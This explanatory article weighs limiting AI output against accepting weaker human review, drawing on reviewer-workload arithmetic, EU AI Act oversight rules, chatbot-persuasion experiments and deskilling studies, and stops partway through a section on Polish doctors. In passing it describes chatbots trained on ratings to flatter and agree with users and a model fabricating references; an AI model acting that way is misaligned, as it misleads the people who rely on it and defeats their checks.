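# Whether to Limit AI Output or Accept Weaker Human Checking

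## The choice between limiting AI output and checking less of it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce text, code and advice faster than people can evaluate them. Where a mistake matters, a person such as a patent examiner, editor, doctor or senior programmer usually still has to approve the result, and that person has no more time than before. When more output arrives than the reviewer can examine properly, the reviewer or their employer has to either limit the output or accept weaker checking.

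Take a reviewer who works 480 minutes a day and needs 10 minutes per item, so that 48 items fill her day. Her colleagues start drafting with AI, and the inflow doubles to 96. She can spend 5 minutes on each item, or examine 48 and let the other 48 through unread, or admit only 48. (A second reviewer would also solve the problem, until the inflow doubles again.)

Suppose, for illustration, that one item in twelve contains a serious error and that a ten-minute examination catches three in four of these errors. If the reviewer admits only 48 items a day, they contain 4 errors on average and she misses 1, just as before AI arrived. If she lets another 48 through unread, their 4 errors also pass, raising the daily total of missed errors from 1 to 5. The organisation also gains 44 sound items. Admitting the unread items is therefore worthwhile only if one missed error does less harm than eleven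 sound items do good, which is probably true of marketing copy but not of drug doses.

The result of spending five minutes on everything is harder to judge, because it depends on how much her accuracy drops when she hurries. If she catches more than 3 of the 8 errors, she does better than she would by leaving half unread. To miss only 1, as she would under the cap, she would have to catch 7 of the 8, which would require reading more accurately in five minutes than she does in ten.

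The cap also creates a backlog. If she holds the other 48 items until tomorrow, another 96 will arrive, so the queue will grow by 48 a day. Unless fewer items come in, most of the delayed work will never get done.

A *human check* is a person's own evaluation of an AI output before she relies on or approves it. *Throttling* means limiting the amount, speed or timing of the AI output that reaches a person or institution, as the cap of 48 does. With her other two choices, the reviewer lets in all the output and accepts weaker checks. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a proposal for protecting reviewers' time, defines "supervisory load" as the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs. How much of her day the work takes depends more on this load than on the number of items alone.

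### What goes on in a human check

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have a set of mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation from others. Epistemic vigilance means looking for reasons to doubt what other people tell us. They argue that it is compatible with trust, though not with blind trust, and compare it to walking down a crowded street. The walker trusts strangers not to bump into her, but she also tracks where they are going, mostly without noticing, and pays closer attention when someone heads straight for her.

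Checking claims takes effort, and people put little effort into checking claims that don't concern them. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed participants statements about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, and Gilbert concluded that people believe first and doubt afterwards. In 2005, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment with statements that would matter if false, such as that Patrick is a good father, and the automatic belief disappeared. Sperber and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that relevance determines how carefully people check claims. Neither experiment involved AI or long documents, so it is a guess, though a reasonable one, that a tired reviewer accepts the seventieth item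 of the day much as the distracted participants accepted false statements about Hopi words.

AI text may also lack the cues that make readers doubt what they read. In a person, hesitation often signals uncertainty, and fluent speech on a hard subject usually signals knowledge. But a language model writes false sentences as fluently as true ones. In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) hypothesizes that chatbots may therefore get past people's vigilance without any deception. He allows that people may learn to adjust, as they learned to discount advertising.

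Three further terms describe what happens when the check weakens. *Automation bias* is the habit of relying on a machine's output automatically. *Overreliance* is the mistake of following AI advice when it is wrong, so someone with a strong automation bias does not overrely when the machine happens to be right. *Cognitive offloading* means using an outside aid to reduce one's own mental work, as people do with shopping lists and calculators, mostly to their benefit. Maynard worries about users who offload the evaluation too, for example by asking the chatbot whether its own answer is correct, which leaves no human check even though a person is still involved.

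### Where to limit output, and how to check less

Throttling can happen in four places:

- **The source.** Someone restricts how much people or machines produce or submit, as when a journal takes only so many papers per author.
- **The interface.** The software withholds the AI's answer, or delays it, until the user has done some thinking.
- **The user's time.** A person keeps certain hours or tasks free of AI.
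- **The organisation's workload.** An employer limits how many items, or how many AI tools, one worker has to oversee.

In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, the behavioural scientist Hallsworth suggests measures of the last two kinds, including a recommended maximum number of AI systems per supervisor and protected time away from oversight. He wants to ease what he calls the verification burden, the mental work of evaluating output one did not produce. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends an interface rule that people record their own judgement before they see the machine's, and workloads that leave time to deliberate.

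Checking less comes in three forms. One is *shallower review*, as when a reviewer gives each item only five minutes. Patent offices offer some evidence of its effects. According to research that Naito cites, when a promotion reduces the hours an examiner gets for each application, the examiner still looks at every application but searches less and grants more patents, which are less valid on average.

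*Review of a sample* means checking some items thoroughly and leaving the rest unchecked. It suits faults that recur. If an AI tool makes the same mistake in every twelfth item, a reviewer who examines 48 of the 96 items will almost certainly come across it, and she can then have the tool corrected for all 96. But she will miss a single disastrous item in the unread half. Organisations can also use sampling to check the reviewers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes auditing a sample of the cases in which the human agreed with the machine, to find out whether the human had actually assessed the output.

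The remaining form *replaces human checks with machine checks*. This is uncontroversial when a program verifies a sum, but disputed when one AI system judges another's prose or diagnosis. Naito objects that a fallible checker needs checking in turn, and that a person who signs in reliance on an unverified checker certifies something no one has reviewed. The objection is persuasive as long as nobody knows how often the checker fails. It is somewhat weaker once an organisation has measured the checker's miss rate on cases with known answers, because the person who signs then has at least a rough idea of the risk she is accepting.

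### What each option costs

The table applies the main costs to the reviewer with 96 items.

| Option | Cost | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Useful output lost or delayed | 48 items a day wait or never arrive, 44 of them sound |
| Throttling | Effort | Colleagues do more of the work themselves, or spend time deciding what is worth sending |
| Throttling | Unequal burdens | A colleague with money finds a way round the cap, and the others queue |
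| Weaker checks | Missed errors | 5 serious errors a day get through instead of 1, if half the items go unread |
| Weaker checks | Lost skill | After years of approving drafts she is worse at spotting a bad one |
| Weaker checks | Responsibility without real control | Her name is on 96 approvals, and she has read 48 items |

A queue is easier to notice than missed errors, which leave no trace in the reviewer's records. In the example, she catches 3 errors a day whether she admits only 48 items or also passes another 48 unread, so her log looks the same while the number of missed errors rises from 1 to 5. Naito makes the general point that institutions respond to the errors they observe, which are the ones somebody caught. An organisation that judges its checks by complaints and logs will therefore tend to underestimate the harm done by weakening them.

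Automation was eroding people's skills before AI chatbots existed. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Automating a job, she argued, leaves the human operator with the parts that people do worst, which Naito summarises as watching a system that usually works and stepping in when it fails in an unfamiliar way. The operator also stops practising, and so gradually loses the skill she needs when she has to step in. Hallsworth gives the example of Air France Flight 447, whose autopilot suddenly failed at high altitude in 2009. The pilots had to fly by hand, which they had rarely done in such conditions, and they stalled the aircraft.

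The last item in the table is what the researcher Madeleine Elish named the "moral crumple zone". The human in an automated system takes the blame for a crash without having had real control, much as the front of a car absorbs the impact. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of human control. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that the law should look at how a person's role is set up, from trivial monitoring to close involvement, before it assigns responsibility. Otherwise, they argue, the human becomes a scapegoat. A reviewer with five minutes per item could fairly be called one, since her employer set the pace and she signs the forms.

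### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a class that includes many used in hiring, education, policing and medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers (the companies that develop such systems) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers must enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

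The article goes further for one kind of system and sets a minimum amount of checking. When a system identifies people remotely by their biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can lift this rule for police, migration, border and asylum work if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The rule doubles the reviewer time each item takes: two reviewers who could check 96 items a day by working separately can check only 48 if both must examine every item.

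Nothing else in Article 14 concerns quantity. It sets no minimum time per output, no maximum number of outputs per overseer and no limit on how long one person may keep watch. The closest rule applies to deployers, the organisations that use the systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", but they remain free to organise their own resources. Hallsworth complains that the Act ignores whether overseers will have the skill, attention or motivation for the job. He overstates the case on skill, since Article 26 requires competence and training, but he is right about attention unless a court one day interprets "necessary support" to include enough time.

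So an employer could send the reviewer 96 high-risk items a day, train her about automation bias, give her a stop button and break no explicit limit. It is debatable whether the system would still count as "effectively overseen". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that an overseer under Article 14 need not take part in every decision, as long as she can intervene. On that reading, reviewing a sample can be lawful. The paper also concedes that it is hard to set a threshold for "effective" without an agreed measure of "safe enough".

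Legal scholars anticipated this weakness. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, criticise lawmakers who respond to an algorithm's failings by adding a person to it. They want rules for the whole arrangement of people and machines, and they use the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an "anti-example". Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find that the final law concentrates on providers and deals inadequately with design and context as causes of automation bias. They also doubt that a duty about awareness of this bias would be easy to enforce. The reviewer's problem is mostly context, since she may know all about automation bias and still have only five minutes for the review. Gaube and colleagues count available time and resources among the conditions of effective oversight, and in their radiology example they include the time a hospital allots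 to reviewing AI outputs as part of the design.

None of this is binding yet. The high-risk rules were to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them in July 2026. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* summarises as areas such as employment, education, law enforcement, migration and justice. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law (Annex I). Systems already in use by the relevant date will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

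The amendment also relaxed a general duty on staff training. Organisations must now support their staff's "AI literacy" but need not guarantee any particular level of it. The amendment also provides for Commission guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, including Article 14. These guidelines would be an obvious place for a standard on reviewers' time if the Commission wants one.

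## Experiments in which people follow a chatbot's wrong answers

Giving reviewers more time, which the AI Act does not require, helps only if they use it to look for errors. In several experiments from 2026, people adopted a chatbot's wrong answers even though they had no time limit.

### Wrong advice on reasoning puzzles

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments run online and at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, with 1,372 participants in all. Each participant attempted seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents.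 Shaw and Nave used reworded puzzles so that participants could not answer from memory.

Some participants had ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model) beside each puzzle and could use it as much as they liked or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on about half the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others, always with a short and confident explanation. Because Shaw and Nave planted the errors, their results show how people respond to wrong answers but not how often chatbots give them.

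In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory. The 121 who had no chatbot solved 45.8% of them. Those who had one solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, although they opened the chat on only a little over half the puzzles. When they opened it, they adopted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without the chatbot. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

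Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, meaning that the user adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which the user keeps thinking. Across the three experiments, when participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73% of the time, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. Participants rejected the answer and solved the puzzle 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7% of the time.

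The 73% figure probably overstates how often people stopped thinking. The planted error was the answer people tend to think of first, so a participant could arrive at it on her own, then open the chat and find it confirmed. Shaw and Nave would still count her as having surrendered, even though she had thought about the puzzle, if poorly. People without a chatbot got more than half the puzzles wrong, so this can't have been rare.

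On average, the chatbot helped people. Right advice raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 14, so people who had a chatbot that was right half the time solved about 51% of the puzzles, 5 points more than people without one. If people used a worse chatbot in the same way, it would still help them overall as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. This average gain is less reassuring for someone reviewing drug doses, because they need to catch individual errors and their confidence wouldn't help them tell where those errors are.

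### Time pressure, payment and feedback

The second experiment, with 485 participants, tested the effect of time pressure. Participants had the chatbot for every puzzle except one, placed at random, and about half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the puzzle without the chatbot, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, it reduced accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the advice was right, and from 20.4% to 12.1% when the advice was wrong. Even with the time limit, people who got correct advice were far more accurate than people who worked without the chatbot and had no time limit.

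People with a time limit followed wrong advice 72% of the time, compared with 75% for those without one. Some of the drop in accuracy must have come from people running out of time, which Shaw and Nave counted as a wrong answer.

In the third experiment, with 450 online participants, one group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for every correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the group that had neither payment nor feedback. The table gives the share of puzzles each group solved.

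| Group | No chatbot | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback improved accuracy in every condition but did not reduce the harm from wrong advice. Without them, people's accuracy was 12 percentage points lower when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot. With them, it was 19 points lower: people solved nearly two-thirds of the puzzles alone, but fewer than half when the chatbot was wrong. The comparison is rough because each participant solved only one puzzle without the chatbot.

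Shaw and Nave always gave payment and feedback together, so their experiment cannot show which of the two made people more careful. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested feedback separately in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). In the largest of the experiments they describe in detail, 420 students first answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then got advice on five of them from a language model. Half the students discussed the questions with the model. On the first four questions, the model argued for the correct answer every time with some of these students and for a wrong answer every time with the others. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer, which was correct. Students were, on average, 95% sure of these answers.

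Some of the students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In this group, the model talked 67% of students out of their correct answer if it had been right four times before, but only 21% if it had been wrong four times. Among students who got no feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be chance. Four wrong answers in a row did not make these students more cautious, because nobody had told them that the answers were wrong.

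Students' trust in the model was high from the first conversation and fell only when they learned of errors, and even then it didn't always fall far. Jones and colleagues had expected students to start out wary and gain trust as the model proved reliable. In an earlier experiment with feedback, a model that had been wrong on all of the first four questions still persuaded 61% of students on the fifth, which was one they were unsure about.

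### Why doubt may fail to start

These results fit Maynard's hypothesis that chatbots get past people's vigilance without deceiving anyone. His explanation depends on how much effort it takes to sound trustworthy. Someone who can explain mortgage law fluently has usually had to study it, and a colleague who helps with a form has given up time to do so, so their fluency and helpfulness are evidence of knowledge and goodwill. A language model produces fluent and helpful text with almost no effort, so the same qualities are little evidence of either.

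Maynard calls these qualities *honest non-signals*. They are honest because the text really is fluent and the chatbot really does respond to the user's problem, but they are non-signals because they don't indicate what they would in a person. Advertising slogans take little effort to write too, but people know that any shop can claim to be the best in town, and why it would want to. A chatbot's answer looks as if someone had taken care over it, and nobody is obviously trying to sell anything, though the company that runs the chatbot may well have something to sell.

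He describes four ways this could weaken vigilance. The simplest is that people tend to believe text that is easy to read. In experiments he cites, statements seemed truer when they were easier to read, even to people who knew better, and the effect persisted after explicit warnings.

A chatbot can also seem like a warm and competent adviser. A human expert with both qualities usually has something to lose by being wrong and will say where her knowledge ends, as a family doctor does when she refers a patient to a cardiologist. A chatbot has nothing to lose, and it often writes just as confidently about subjects on which it had little training data.

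Maynard's third mechanism is that people leave evaluation to the chatbot itself. The last is flattery. Developers train chatbots on people's ratings of answers, and Maynard cites research by Sharma and colleagues in which raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. Training on such ratings produces a chatbot that tends to agree with its users. People normally distrust flatterers because they suspect a motive, but they don't see one in a chatbot.

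Maynard expects this to matter less when users have been warned that the system may mislead them, know that they are making an important decision, repeatedly get clear feedback about errors, know the subject well, or compare the chatbot's answer with other sources. None of the experiments tested comparison with other sources, but they are relevant to the other four conditions.

Feedback is the best-supported condition, based on results from Jones and colleagues that also support the condition about knowledge. In their first two experiments, students began by discussing a question they felt sure about with the model. When the model disagreed with them, it persuaded 84% if it argued for the truth and 57% if it argued for a falsehood. True claims had no such advantage on questions students felt unsure about. A student who knows some physics can check the model's argument against that knowledge,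 but 57% is still a large share to persuade of a falsehood.

Mild warnings look less promising. Jones and colleagues got the results above from students who had read in advance that their adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically. A blunter warning might do more.

The evidence on important decisions is mixed. Shaw and Nave's 20-cent payments may have helped people reject wrong advice, but that is a small stake, and nobody in these experiments faced a decision with lasting consequences.

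Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users may be more exposed than others. They use chatbots more, and they may check less carefully because they trust themselves to notice errors. They may also be better at finding reasons for whatever they have come to believe. In one of his examples, an expert programmer catches every invented function name but doesn't notice that the chatbot has influenced how she frames the problem. He says nobody has tested this idea.

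The existing results count against the simplest version of the idea. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed wrong advice less often. People who enjoy effortful thinking also did better when the chatbot was wrong, and Jones and colleagues found that such people were the hardest to persuade. But a puzzle with one correct answer leaves little room for the kind of influence Maynard worries about in the case of the programmer. The experiments also didn't have anyone use a chatbot for months, long enough for habits to form or skills to fade.

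### Are people really so easy to fool?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier would be sceptical of much of this. In his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people are hard to deceive, and that most propaganda and advertising fails, because people are suspicious of new claims that conflict with their beliefs. His objection comes from the theory of epistemic vigilance, which he helped develop and which Maynard also uses.

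Maynard's main evidence that AI may be different is a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, with nearly 77,000 participants and 19 language models. By his account, AI-generated messages in the study changed attitudes more than human-written ones did. He concedes that the study measured short-term changes of opinion on particular topics, and so did not test whether vigilance had failed.

Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, replies more directly. He argues that Mercier is right about human speakers, because a person who sounds confident damages her reputation if she turns out to be wrong. Listeners can also ask what she stands to gain, how often she has been right before and where she heard the claim. A model trained to produce text that readers like sounds like a reliable speaker, but without any of these safeguards. In Kubsch's view,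 people's vigilance works as well as it ever did, but the cues it relies on no longer indicate reliability.

Citations only partly restore that connection, since an invented reference looks just like a real one. In a check cited by Kubsch, 44.5% of the references were fabricated in research proposals that a leading model drafted without access to the literature. A reader who can't judge the source has to judge the content, which requires some knowledge of the subject.

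Kubsch's paper is theoretical, but we can use the experiments to test part of the exchange. If chatbots could not acquire a reputation at all, four wrong answers should have made no difference to the students in Jones and colleagues' experiment. The wrong answers made a great deal of difference when students got feedback, much as Mercier would expect, but none when they didn't, as Kubsch would expect. So people can learn caution towards a chatbot, as Maynard himself allows, provided they find out when it is wrong.

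That proviso is a serious problem for reviewers, because their records don't show the errors they miss. A missed error may be discovered months later in another department, if at all. Reviewers are therefore more like the students without feedback, who kept believing a model that had been wrong every time.

### How much of this is due to fluency?

Maynard's mechanism remains unproven. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave all its answers in the same confident style, and they did not compare it with a human adviser. Participants may have followed it because it wrote fluently, because they reasonably believed that ChatGPT is good at puzzles, or because they did not feel like thinking. A proper test would present the same wrong answer in both confident and hesitant wording, and attribute it sometimes to a person and sometimes to a chatbot.

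Jones and colleagues come closest to such a test. Half the students in their large experiment had no conversation with the model and saw only a one-line message saying which answer the AI assistant considered correct. On the final question, 17% of these students switched to the model's answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. The way a model presents its answer therefore matters a good deal, but the conversations may have changed students' minds through their arguments rather than their fluent prose. Since the one-line message had no eloquence and still led one student in six to give up an answer they had been nearly certain of, at least some of the effect must come from what people already believe about AI.

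In another experiment, Jones and colleagues compared language models with human advisers drawn from the other participants. The models persuaded people 83% of the time and the human advisers 65%. Maynard would predict this gap, but it could also arise because a language model knows more physics than most students and types faster. Flattery was the persuasive strategy most closely associated with success, which fits Maynard's point about chatbots that agree with their users. But flattery may not have caused the success if the models flattered people most when the conversation was already going well.

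### Limiting the amount or changing how it sounds

If fluent text lulls people into believing it, one could give them less of it or make it sound less certain. The experiments provide little support for limiting quantity alone. Shaw and Nave's participants worked on only seven puzzles, and those of Jones and colleagues received advice on only five questions, one at a time, yet they still followed wrong advice. If the reviewer's employer cuts her queue from 96 items to 48, she may accept a fluent error as readily as before.

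A cap gives the reviewer more time, which helps somewhat. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, regular users of the chatbot who got wrong advice solved 12% of the puzzles with a 30-second limit and 20% with no limit. In the third, payment and feedback raised the equivalent figure from 27% to 41%. Puzzles differ from patent applications, but these figures suggest a cap will achieve more if the reviewer also learns of her mistakes. An employer could arrange this by planting known errors in her queue and telling her straight away whether she caught them.

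The case for changing how the output sounds is stronger, since a few confident answers were enough to mislead people. Maynard suggests that developers make chatbots express appropriate uncertainty and state their limitations. Shaw and Nave suggest showing a confidence score or a signal of uncertainty beside the answer. None of these researchers tested such changes, so the support is indirect. The warnings would also have to appear mainly on doubtful answers, because users will soon ignore a chatbot that hedges everything. Maynard also notes that users value fluency and helpfulness in these products, which gives developers a reason not to change them.

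Kubsch doubts that design can solve the problem, because a well-designed interface protects people only while they are using it. He would rather teach people to be vigilant everywhere. But he has not tested that either, and the results for students who got no feedback suggest that people would learn vigilance slowly unless teachers told them when they had been fooled.

Some evidence supports another kind of limit, on whether people see an AI answer at all. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, those without AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could ask an AI model. The model was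 nearly always wrong, because the researchers had chosen questions it was likely to fail. In the experiment that measured confidence, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 and lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't have been sensible reliance on a good tool, because the tool was bad. But the participants didn't know that, and anyone who had found chatbots reliable about films had some reason to believe this one. Their loss still matters for a reviewer, who often needs to say that she can't tell whether an item is correct.

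Financial incentives restored little of this willingness to decline questions. In one experiment, some participants won 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining, and they were reminded of this before every question. Of these participants, those without AI declined 41% of the time and those with access to it only 8%.

It made little difference whether people asked for the advice. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, and no money was at stake, participants declined to answer 1% of the time, compared with 35% for those who saw no AI answer. This supports using *cognitive forcing* with reviewers, in which the software withholds the AI's answer until the reviewer has thought about the question. A daily cap would not have the same effect, because reviewers would still see the AI's answer from the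 start on every item within the cap.

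## What people can do after AI help is withdrawn

The experiments with planted errors tested people while they could use a chatbot. A reviewer's employer also needs to know what she can do without one, because checking an answer often takes the same skill as producing it. To confirm that (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5 is 11/20, someone has to do the calculation. If years of ready-made answers have left the reviewer unable to do it, her approval is no evidence that the answer is right.

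*Deskilling* is the usual name for the problem Bainbridge described, the loss of an ability through lack of practice when a machine does the task. People often use the word for other harms too. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) help to separate these in *Is AI making us stupid?*. A student who hands her exercises to AI may never acquire the skill they were meant to teach. A professional may lose a skill she already has, which is deskilling in the strict sense. Heavy use of AI might also weaken basic abilities that people need for every task, such as attention and working memory. A failure to learn would mostly affect new reviewers, and a loss of skill would mostly affect experienced ones. A general decline would harm both groups, even at tasks they had never given to AI.

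### Ten minutes of help with fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited online. In each trial, one group worked through a series of problems with OpenAI's GPT-5 model in a sidebar, and a control group worked alone. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems unaided. The whole session took about 15 minutes.

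In the two trials on fractions, the assistant had each problem's solution in advance, so anyone who typed "answer?" immediately got the correct answer. Any harm therefore had to come from the help itself rather than from wrong advice, as with Shaw and Nave's chatbot.

Participants got the same pay however many problems they solved, and they could press a "skip" button without penalty. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone has given up, since there was no penalty for a wrong guess either. The table shows how the groups did on the three final problems, after the researchers removed people who failed an attention check or fell below a minimum skill level.

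| Trial | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial had 12 practice problems, from simple sums such as 3/5 + 1/4 to three-step calculations. While the AI group had the assistant, they solved more problems than the control group and skipped fewer. Both differences reversed when they lost access to the assistant.

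But the researchers' rule for excluding people distorted this comparison. They removed anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to exclude people who couldn't do fractions. That rule and the attention check removed 41 of 163 people in the control group but only 6 of 191 in the AI group, because people who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the assistant's answers. The AI group therefore probably contained more weak students at the final test, which would have widened the gap.

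Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and designed the second trial to avoid it. Everyone first attempted three easy problems alone, and the researchers removed those who solved none. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions to the easy problems, which everyone had already seen, and took it away when they removed the AI group's assistant, so that both groups experienced the same interruption. This time the groups lost similar shares of their members, 12% and 13%. The gap in problems solved shrank from 16 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

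The third trial used practice questions for the SAT, an American university entrance test. Participants read two short texts that disagreed, for example about whether e-sports are sports, and chose how one author would reply to the other. They answered five questions with or without AI help and then three alone. The AI group scored 13 points lower and skipped more often, although this was the smallest trial and counted any answer in under five seconds as a skip.

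Probably no one forgot how to multiply fractions in ten minutes. Part of the gap may have come from practice that the control group got and the AI group missed. One of the three final fraction problems was an exact repeat of a practice problem, so people who had worked it out earlier had an advantage over those who had copied the answer. But the final reading questions were all new, and five practice questions are unlikely to make an adult a better reader, so a drop in effort is a more likely explanation for the reading gap.

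Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why effort might drop. People who have just seen problems solved in seconds may find the same work slow and tiresome when they have to do it themselves. They have also had no chance to find out what they can manage alone, so they may give up on problems they could have solved. The researchers measured neither process. Giving up also does not explain the whole difference between the groups. Of the fraction problems that people attempted at the end, the AI group solved 71% and the control group 82% in the first trial, and 79% and 83% in the second.

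A reviewer may try harder than these participants, who had little reason to persist for a flat fee of about three dollars, but she may also use AI all day for years. The trials tested people only once, immediately after the help stopped, so they can't show whether the effect grows with use or disappears within an hour. In Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes* (2026), Liu says the worry is about "desirable difficulties", the struggle that builds skill over time. The trials give a reason to believe this prediction about long-term use, but they didn't test it.

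### Asking for answers or asking for hints

At the end of the second trial, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. Of these participants, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% had not used it. Those who asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, almost the same as the control group.

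This comparison was not randomised, because participants chose how to use the assistant and reported their use afterwards. People who ask for hints may simply be keener on solving problems. The three groups scored similarly on the three easy problems at the start, but such a short test is a poor measure of how much someone likes a challenge.

People who ignored the assistant solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group. Neither group had any help from AI, so the 12-point gap must come mostly from differences between the people who chose to ignore the assistant and those in the control group. Differences between people could also explain some or all of the 11-point gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers.

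The random assignment allows a rough estimate of the harm to people who asked for answers. Access to the assistant lowered the average score by 6 points. If all of this harm fell on the 61% who asked for answers, they lost an average of about 10 points. The figure is smaller if asking for hints also did some harm. Copying answers probably lowered their scores, but the trial doesn't show whether the same people would have done better with hints.

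A trial in a Turkish secondary school comes closer to an answer, because the researchers decided which kind of help each student got. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which involved nearly a thousand students in the autumn of 2023. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, they came from about fifty classes in three year groups and practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. One group had only textbooks and notes. A second had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which drew on advice from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

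The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that students with GPT Base did 48% better on the practice problems than those with textbooks, and students with GPT Tutor did 127% better. When they then worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than those who had never had it. According to Cash and colleagues' summary, those who had used GPT Tutor did no worse than the textbook group.

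This is much better evidence that the kind of help matters. It doesn't isolate the effect of withholding answers, since GPT Tutor also had the teachers' input. Students who used GPT Tutor did more than twice as well as their classmates in practice, but their results after the AI was withdrawn were merely no worse than their classmates'. The trial clearly shows that work done with AI can be a misleading guide to what someone has learned. Judged by their AI-assisted work, the GPT Base students might seem well ahead of those with textbooks, though they had learned less. An employer who judged trainee reviewers this way might make the same mistake.

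The students used GPT-4, which is now an old model. A newer one would make fewer mistakes in mathematics, but Liu and colleagues found a similar drop with an assistant that had the solutions in advance, so mistakes were not the only problem. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a review that pools many studies, found no significant difference between versions of ChatGPT in their effect on learning. This is only weak evidence about newer models, because the versions it discusses, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are old.

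Some evidence also suggests that the loss lasts. In a later study by some of the same researchers, students trained at a game with AI help available on demand. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that the gap in performance was still there weeks after the training ended. The students said they had known that overusing the help would hurt their learning, but asked for it anyway when a position was difficult. A 2026 analysis of 3.2 million exercises on a teaching program points the same way. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's AI use, reports that after ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on problems that AI could solve, and later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered.

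### Polish doctors before and after AI

Studies of students who never learned a topic can't show whether experts lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence on that question comes from four medical centres in Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Each had done more than 2,000 of these examinations, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

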